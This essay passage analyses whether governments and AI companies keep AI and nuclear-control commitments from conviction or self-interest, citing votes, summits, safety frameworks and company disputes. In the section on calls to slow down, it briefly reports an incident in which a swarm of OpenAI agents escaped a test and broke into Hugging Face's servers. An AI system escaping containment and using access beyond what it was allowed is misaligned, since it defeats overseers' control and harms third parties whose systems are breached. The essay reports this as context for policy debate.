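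Some of them may have thought it wrong to make such a promise. But the survey had told everyone that failing to comply could damage the country's credibility, so concern for reputation could have produced the same answers in both groups. Hafner-Burton and colleagues favour reputation and informal retaliation as explanations, partly because the more patient participants reacted more strongly to the risk of default. Patient people should worry more about losing trust years later, but patience gives them no obvious reason to object more strongly to broken promises on principle. This is a clever way to distinguish the motives, though patient people may also be more conscientious. The finding on enforcement is also uncertain, because with so few participants the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way around the 3-point difference.

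Many more experiments have tested whether ordinary citizens change their views when they learn what international law requires. Chilton and Linos reviewed this research in *Preferences and Compliance with International Law* (2021). In the American studies, information about international law or norms usually moved opinion towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points.

| Policy | What some respondents learned | Change in support |
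|---|---|---|
| Torture of enemy combatants | It would violate American treaty commitments | About 6 points lower |
| Solitary confinement | Treaties the United States has signed prohibit it | 4 points lower than after general information about human rights |
| Drone strikes | They violate another state's sovereignty, or kill too many civilians under the laws of war | 6 to 8 points lower |
| An import restriction | It would break an international agreement and lead to a suit at the World Trade Organization | 10 points lower |
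| A humanitarian intervention | The United Nations has approved it | About 20 points higher |

People may respond to this information because they think a country should keep its word, because they expect a breach to bring retaliation, or because they assume that a policy other countries have agreed on probably works. In one experiment on the conduct of war, a legal argument shifted opinion by 12 points. Adding a moral argument had no further effect, but adding that the other side had also promised to follow the law raised the shift to 16 points, so at least some respondents seem to have seen the law as a bargain. In another experiment, a United Nations recommendation on health insurance or maternity leave shifted Americans' opinions more than advice from American experts did. Legal duty cannot explain that result, because the recommendation was not binding, but trust in the United Nations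 might.

The size of the shift is also a poor measure of how far people have internalized a norm. People who already think torture is wrong will oppose it whether or not the survey mentions a treaty, so a public that had completely internalized the ban would show no change. Chilton and Linos call the underlying problem pretreatment, because people in the comparison group may have learned about the law before the survey began. Information about the ban on torture changed the opinions of civilians but not of military veterans. The veterans may have rejected the norm, considered it irrelevant, or already taken the law into account after learning it in training.

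One study found similar responses in the United States, India and Australia. But Chilton and Linos report some backlash where politicians have made international law a partisan issue, and say responses in Israel and Turkey may differ from the American pattern. A change in opinion does not necessarily change policy. The hypothetical president who kept the treaty when belief rose from 20 to 30 percent would have ignored the same ten-point rise from a different starting level.

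### From an answer to a decision

Surveys are good evidence about the public. If scholars say that Americans find nuclear use unthinkable, and half of a national sample considers and chooses it, the claim is doubtful, even if the survey's scenario is artificial. Surveys are much weaker evidence about what a government would do, since an American president can order a nuclear strike without voters' approval. Sagan and Valentino concluded only that public opinion was "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons (quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war*). A president might still refuse to use them for reasons that most respondents did not share.

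Hafner-Burton and colleagues note that policy elites tend to be more patient and strategic than the students and others who usually take part in experiments. Officials should therefore care more about reputation and retaliation, and might follow more rules than the public would without believing in them more strongly. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of declassified American war games found that the officials and officers who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A war game is pretence, but the players argue with colleagues and face opponents who respond, as they would in a crisis. The players' restraint came partly from fear of escalation and of how others would judge the United States, so it is not clear evidence of a taboo.

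Reaction times are further removed from government. A cabinet that debates a decision for two weeks does nothing comparable to pausing for half a second at a keyboard, and a minister who answers slowly in private may still follow a legal adviser's recommendation without hesitation. Interviews such as Checkel's and Johnston's ask the relevant officials about real decisions, but the officials know which answers would make them look good. Experiments avoid some of that problem by assigning the circumstances at random, but they ask people about decisions that most of them will never make.

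American voters had no say in the decision to bomb Hiroshima, because they did not know the weapon existed. In a Gallup poll later that month, 85 percent approved of the bombing. The poll is evidence of what Americans would accept after the fact, but to find out why Harry Truman used the bomb, historians have had to turn to diaries, minutes and his advisers' recollections.

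## Do governments follow AI norms from conviction or convenience?

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House summary (2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official account made the same point. In a briefing transcribed by the White House (2024), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the two countries had never made this statement before. There is no public evidence that either government has since broken the promise, but this is weak evidence of conviction, because neither seems to have wanted to break it. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Sullivan said nobody had feared that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons,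 and he called the principle a good place to start.

### The decision no leader wants to give away

The most obvious explanation is coincidence of interest. Leaders rarely want to surrender control of nuclear weapons, their greatest power, to a machine whose mistake could destroy their country. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An automatic launch system acting on the same data might have started a nuclear war.

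Yet a state could have reasons to automate nuclear launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in case an American strike killed its leaders. If Soviet leaders had switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would have passed the authority to launch to officers in a bunker. Its designers also considered a version without the officers, which the Soviet Union did not adopt. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system based on AI.

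If a nuclear war would be equally disastrous however it began, automating launch decisions is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an enemy attack, by making retaliation more certain, more than it raises the chance of a mistaken launch. To use invented figures, suppose automation would prevent an attack in one year out of 10,000 but cause a mistaken launch in one year out of 1,000. A government would then keep people in charge whether or not it had promised to. But suppose better software cut mistaken launches to one year in 100,000, and faster missiles meant that automation would prevent an attack in one year out of 5,000. The promise would be tested only in this second case, because automation would remove twenty times as much risk as it added.

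At that point the two countries could be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be tempted to automate, but both would be worse off if both did, because each would be exposed to the other's mistakes. Fear that the other would automate in response would be a weak restraint, since neither country can easily see what software the other has installed. But cheating in secret would bring less benefit, because automatic retaliation deters only an enemy who knows about it, though the Soviet Union still kept Perimeter secret. The other two patterns, coercion and coordination, explain less. Neither country can easily coerce the other. Coordination might help them agree on what "human control" means, but each has reason to keep its own people in charge even if the other doesn't.

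Evidence against coincidence of interest would require a government that saw an advantage in automation and turned it down. For example, its military might conclude in a secret study that automation would make the country safer, and its leaders might still refuse because they thought a person should answer for such a decision. Continued restraint after a rival had automated would also be some evidence of belief. No such case is publicly known. The Soviet decision to keep officers in the bunker comes closest, but fear of an accident explains it at least as well as a moral objection does.

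In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, and China waited another six months to make the promise. Perhaps Chinese officials wanted to keep their options open or get something in return. Either way, they seem to have thought the promise mattered a little. In December 2024 Congress wrote into law the principle that a person must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That law makes the American promise harder to abandon, whatever future officials believe.

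A year later the UN General Assembly adopted a broader demand for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). No nuclear-armed state voted for it, so all 118 supporters were promising to control weapons they did not have. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

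The opponents' reasons suggest that they are tempted by what AI could do for these systems. According to a summary by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the United States, Britain and France complained that the text left out AI's potential benefits, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia said the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. A comparison by the analyst Alice Saltini, reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, found that American, Chinese and Russian officials all emphasise AI's value in supporting nuclear decisions, for instance by improving early warning. The Lima promise covers the final decision, which no leader wants to give away, but not the warning and analysis that leaders do want to automate, so a president with six minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still formally be in control.

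The votes against are evidence that governments take such declarations seriously. In Goldsmith and Posner's model of insincere talk, every government makes a declaration if doing so has no downside. Six nuclear powers declined to make this one, and RSIS infers that they wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct. However, governments could take declarations seriously purely out of concern for their reputations.

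### Who signs promises about military AI

States give up more when they make promises about AI in conventional weapons, because their armies already want the technology. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and each summit produced a non-binding document. The UN has voted every year since 2023 on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input.

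| Round | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 45 states | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | For | Abstained |
| UN General Assembly vote, 2024 | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstaining | For | Abstained |
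| UN General Assembly vote, 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining | Against | Abstained |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed the declaration there (Pandey, 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements later that month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2026) lists 45. Governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma" over whether to restrict themselves, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. But delegates also told Reuters that some countries hesitated because they were unsure about relations between Europe and the United States. A government can therefore refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to AI.

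In February 2023, the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. More than fifty states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It required little change from the Pentagon, whose 2012 directive already called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The declaration's first version also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed from November 2023 left this out.

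The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025. Its delegation said the text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", as Klare reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The resolution passed and led to three days of talks in Geneva the following June, which Klare covered in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The technology had improved between the two votes, but the more obvious change was that Donald Trump had replaced Biden. Some of Biden's officials may have believed in the norm, but the American government had not internalized it enough for it to survive their departure.

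The votes of countries near Russia are more puzzling. In 2024 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained on autonomous weapons, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre. This fits self-interest, since these countries might need such weapons to defend themselves. Yet of these six, only Poland abstained again in 2025, though Russia was no less of a threat. One possible reason is that the 2025 resolution required less. The 2024 text had created a new UN forum on the weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Stop Killer Robots was disappointed that the 2025 text did not require further consultations (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In 2026 support remained high, at 163 states, according to the group's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

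Negotiators came closer to a binding rule in Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). More than 70 were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In November the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures,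 which about 100 countries supported.

In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Deen (2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the agreement avoided the word "negotiate" and that Russia had insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia at least was open about not wanting the norm. The motives of a treaty's supporters are harder to judge, because many of them have no prospect of leading the world in these weapons and a ban would protect them from countries that do.

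The war in Ukraine is a better test of conviction than any vote. Both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can find its own way has a large advantage. In 2025 the analyst Kateryna Bondar reported that software steering a drone over the last part of its flight could raise its chance of hitting the target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A person usually still chooses the target in such systems. Letting the software choose would be the next step, and the drone would then not need a radio link at all. According to Newsday, activists say that armed forces have already used drones that can strike independently, but only in a few cases.

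This restraint could reflect belief, but armies also have a practical reason for it, because software that confuses two kinds of armoured vehicle may attack its own side. If software becomes as good as a pilot at recognising targets, the two explanations will predict different behaviour. Convenience would be a poor explanation if an army still kept a human in charge and lost battles it could have won. If the army switched to software as soon as it was reliable enough, its earlier restraint would look like caution about a new weapon.

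### Safety statements that nobody can break

The statements from summits on civilian AI are even easier to follow. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement on safety. In Paris in February 2025, China was among about sixty countries that signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

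The British government gave almost the opposite reason for refusing. It said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, which the government denied. Britain had signed in 2024 when China did not, and in 2025 the two switched, probably because the contents of the statements had changed rather than how much either country cared about AI safety. The Paris text had much more about access to AI and its benefits, which suited China, and little about catastrophic risk.

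In February 2026, the United States and China both joined the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which relied on voluntary initiatives. That same month, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a 40-member UN scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The US government was apparently willing to endorse safe AI in general terms, but not to support a permanent body that would report on it.

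Rationalists hardly need to explain compliance with these statements, because it is difficult to say what would count as a breach. A government that recognises a risk and then does nothing about it has not broken its word, so these norms can't be tested in their present form.

### Does China mean what it says about AI safety?

The Chinese government has said for several years that AI must stay under human control. It used nearly those words in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, which also called for testing systems according to their level of risk. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee promised to set up oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a framework that discussed the danger of losing control of AI.

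Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in August 2024 that these concerns had spread from scientists to senior officials. By then, prominent Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, had joined Western colleagues in warning of catastrophic risks. The Party's promise is stronger evidence than a speech to foreigners, because a Central Committee decision guides Chinese officials. Sheehan also thought the concern was still tied to great-power competition, and he was unsure how much it would change policy.

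Sceptics can cite the same documents. In the 2023 initiative, China also condemned countries that obstruct others' AI development, while the United States was restricting Chinese access to advanced chips. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and much of what officials regulate under that name is political content. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security argued in 2023 that, whatever China's leaders said, the country's record of concealing and mishandling disasters made an AI catastrophe there more likely.

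China's position on autonomous weapons is the sceptics' best case. In 2018 it announced support for banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. In a 2022 paper it described the weapons it considered unacceptable as lethal, indiscriminate, able to evolve by themselves, free of human involvement throughout a mission, and impossible to switch off. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody could switch off, so a ban limited to such weapons would require almost no restraint. China has also abstained on the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023 (Computer Weekly reported the first vote). But most countries vote in favour, so a government that only wanted to look good would probably do the same.

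China's domestic rules come closer to a test of conviction, because following them costs companies money. A draft from April 2023 would have required companies to ensure that generative AI's output was true and accurate. After Chinese companies and academics objected, regulators asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy in the final version, published in July, and exempted research that companies did not offer to the public. They kept the requirement that AI uphold "core socialist values". When safety rules threatened to slow Chinese companies down, regulators relaxed the parts that mattered least to the Party's hold on power.

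That was a sensible way to treat an unworkable rule, and other governments have made similar compromises, so it doesn't show that China's concern about catastrophic risk is insincere. The regulations also dealt mainly with ordinary products. Even a purely self-interested government could sincerely fear losing control of AI, because that fear would be in China's own interest. The best evidence of a commitment beyond convenience would be a decision to delay a powerful Chinese model over such a risk while American companies were pulling ahead. The public record is too short, and includes too little of what Chinese leaders say in private, to show what they would do.

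### Britain's line in the sand

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree to a "Manchester Compact". The compact would commit them to ensuring that people can direct AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check developers' work, and that the public can trust that AI is used for good.

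Burnham had reasons to worry. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham also said that AI tools appeared to have helped attackers break into the systems of Britain's work and pensions department a few days earlier. His government has committed another £500 million to testing advanced AI, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That spending is better evidence of conviction than a speech, but a government that cared only about its own country's security would spend the money too.

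Britain also has less to lose than the United States or China from a limit on the most advanced AI. Google DeepMind is based there, but an American company owns it. Britain's record is less clear where it has something to protect. In December 2025, under Burnham's predecessor Keir Starmer, it voted against the UN demand for human control of nuclear command systems. Britain had already promised to keep people in charge of its own nuclear weapons, so it was not rejecting the principle, but the vote suggests that the government disliked having other countries write the rule.

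If AI could speed up its own development, a country that let it do so might gain a decisive lead over one that insisted on human direction. The temptation to allow this would be much greater than any that governments have faced over the nuclear promise or the summit statements. The proposed compact is still only a set of principles, so nobody can judge whether Britain or any other country would keep it. An early sign would be whether Britain was willing to bind Google DeepMind by law while foreign competitors remained free to continue.

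## Do AI companies keep safety promises that cost them something?

Companies that build advanced AI promised to handle it safely before most governments had laws on it. But they compete for customers, investors and staff, so keeping a promise to test for longer, or to wait, can soon put them at a disadvantage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even well-meaning developers have competitive reasons to neglect risks that fall on other people.

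In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Chips that run safety experiments can't train or run a product at the same time, so keeping the promise would have meant continually giving up computing power that could have gone to products. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI had disbanded the team that May, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

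### Cheap promises and expensive ones

Most promises are harder to check. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models before release, guard them from theft and report their limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looks for evidence of each in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Companies met 53 percent of the indicators on average, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

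| What the companies had promised | Companies that publicly showed they did it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk on the White House list | 2 of 16 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |

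The items at the top required little or nothing of the companies. A company that reports what its model can do is also advertising it. All 16 companies got credit for the forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, whether or not they shared any information with each other there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute direct access to their models. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and pictures, though half of the 16 didn't make models that produce either.

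This is roughly what a rationalist would predict, though the worst result fits less well. The companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and 11 of them scored zero. Yet a purely selfish company would want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable asset. Some companies may have said little because describing their defences would help attackers, and Wang and colleagues gave no credit for anything a company kept private. Some signatories also hardly develop models.

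The study also has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't establish what the commitments changed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices suited the commitments better. That would be a selection effect, like the one von Stein found among governments that accepted the IMF's Article VIII.

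At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies went further and promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they would test for and how they would respond. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest grade, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most of them could have promised much more by adopting measures already in other companies' frameworks.

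Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, not whether companies followed them. For major steps such as pausing development, most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" and leave unclear who makes the final decision. This wording makes it hard to judge later whether a company kept its word, since a company that promised only to consider a pause could continue development without breaking that promise.

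### Promises to stop

A promise to stop building could set a developer back more than any other, since its competitors may carry on. The three companies that many people regard as leading the field have all rewritten their promises to stop.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, ruled out further development of any model that would still pose a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, allowed for putting a model on hold if it reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the framework's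 measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. A footnote in the 2024 version of its policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In February 2026, the company gave up its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included this in a list of nine complaints. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list and the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

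The obvious explanation for the revisions is commercial. Each one protects a company from being the only one to stop, just as a navy in the fishing-boat dilemma will hold back only while its rival does. But a sincere wish to make a catastrophe less likely would lead to the same clause. Someone with that aim will stop only if stopping helps, and may think it useless or even harmful if less careful companies would take the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine roughly this reason. Someone who thinks it wrong to build a dangerous model would refuse whatever anyone else did, so the revisions are good evidence that the companies had not internalized an unconditional rule against building what they can't make safe. They don't show whether the companies' leaders sincerely want to reduce the overall danger.

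Liability may also have been a factor. Under a 2025 California law, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, so a company now has a reason to promise less in writing. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on models it uses internally. The California law can't explain what OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in early 2025, because it passed months later, but the European Union was already drafting a code of practice that would ask for such frameworks.

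Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals with target dates. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished one of them on 6 October, almost three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around the company's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic kept a useful promise, but it judged the result itself and didn't have to hold back a product to achieve it.

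### Weapons and surveillance

Companies have also promised not to sell AI for certain uses, and the business they lose as a result is easier to see. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, which would have been a problem whatever its principles were.

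In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They may have sincerely changed their minds, as many people did after Russia invaded Ukraine. But Google's incentives had also changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all moved to allow military work in the previous few months, so keeping the list would have left that business to competitors. Google's staff also had less power. In 2018 managers gave in to a protest when ignoring it would have risked losing engineers who were hard to replace. In 2024 they dismissed about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government. If the pledge depended mainly on employees' convictions, it would have weakened as they lost influence,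 whatever the executives believed.

Anthropic faced a similar choice a year later and decided differently. It had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and wanted written assurance that the military would not use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic：嘴上安全，心里生意？* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company. Anthropic held to its terms. Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, the Pentagon applied the label, and OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the department.

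The $200 million contract was a small sacrifice, equal to about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 by 虎嗅网's figures. The label was a much bigger threat, because it could drive away other customers that do business with the military. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes investors who complained that Amodei would not listen even to industry veterans about dangers this serious. Evidently, not everyone whose main concern was their investment saw the dispute as clever marketing.

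The refusal still had some of the effects of clever marketing. Claude went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, and Anthropic strengthened its reputation among the engineers it most wants to hire. It may have hoped for these benefits, but it could not have counted on them. Fear of blame could also explain the limit on weapons, since Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough to operate them without people. That motive applies less well to surveillance, which AI can already do effectively. Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance is therefore better evidence of conviction, though a company might also fear its customers' reaction if they learned that it had agreed.

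### The calls to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for limits on the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was improving much faster because it was now helping to build its own successors, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was also alarmed by a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments try to reach an understanding with China.

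Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described their new position as safety over growth, "even at a cost". Amodei, however, wrote in his own essay that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he says but puts his commercial ambitions first, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also objects that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. He adds that evaluators who depend on a company for access are likely to end up outmatched or looking for a job there. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls Amodei's proposal a moat, meaning a barrier that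 keeps competitors out.

The decision to go public is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. Anthropic went public in November, and people close to it told reporters that this suited its safety commitments because a listed company would face more disclosure and outside scrutiny. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it would be unwise while work on safety was unfinished. Since the two companies used the same norm to justify opposite decisions, an observer can learn very little about either from that justification.

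On 30 November, Amodei set out what a law might contain in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Hassabis endorsed Andy Burnham's proposed pact. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted that in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no law.

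David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that such rules impose fixed costs, which large companies can absorb and small ones can't. If compliance cost each company a hypothetical $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1 percent of revenue from a company with $60 billion in revenue, but half from one with $100 million. The objection is strongest if the rules cover the small, specialised models that Sacks has in mind, and much weaker if they cover only the most powerful models, which hardly any start-up can afford to train.

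A speed limit could help the leading company even if every company it covers is large. If Anthropic is four months ahead of a competitor and both have to wait 90 days between models, it will still be four months ahead afterwards and will have spent less to stay there. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wanted to slow down and feared being overtaken would ask for the same law, because it would bind everyone.

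Some details of the proposal would hurt Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that follow the federal rules should still be liable for harm they carelessly cause. A company that only wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points.

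Until recently Anthropic asked for something closer to that. Calvin also complains about a draft bill that the company shared with Congress and that later leaked. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the bill would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled this better. A document that a company doesn't expect the public to read is usually a better guide to what it wants than its public statements, though this one may also reflect what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. Amodei may have changed his mind or responded to embarrassment. Either way, Anthropic will now find it awkward to lobby for the earlier version because of what he has published, much as western European governments found it awkward to disown their promises to the east.

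Anthropic also decided on its own to postpone the release of its most advanced new models and to delay training the next one by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company had already dropped its promise to slow down, so it was not simply following its own rule. However, its shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have expected the delay to do little damage, or feared something worse. Six weeks is also short enough that a company might have waited that long just to avoid lawsuits over a model that hacks other people's computers. Self-interest would be a much less convincing explanation if Anthropic extended the delay for months while its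 competitors released better models.

Some people who fear advanced AI think the plan requires too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, which he thinks would have to last many years. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He may well believe this, but the belief also allows Anthropic to stay in business.

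Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of choices that he says were expensive for Anthropic. Besides the Pentagon dispute, it includes strict filters against biological weapons, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and support for chip export controls. Mowshowitz agrees that these came at substantial cost. Amodei admits that a sceptic could find an ulterior motive for each one. The filters reduce the risk of a ruinous lawsuit, for example, and the export controls hold back Chinese competitors. But a sceptic needs a different motive for each item, while concern about safety would explain them all. That somewhat favours conviction, although Amodei picked the items himself and Calvin's list supports the opposite conclusion.

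### What the staff believe

Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which good practices spread through hiring. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in it. If he is right, the other companies adopt the practice to compete for staff, which is compliance in Kelman's sense, and only the recruits need to have internalized the norm. 虎嗅网 reports that 44 people have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine the other way, but some may have moved for money, since Anthropic's shares had been rising fast.

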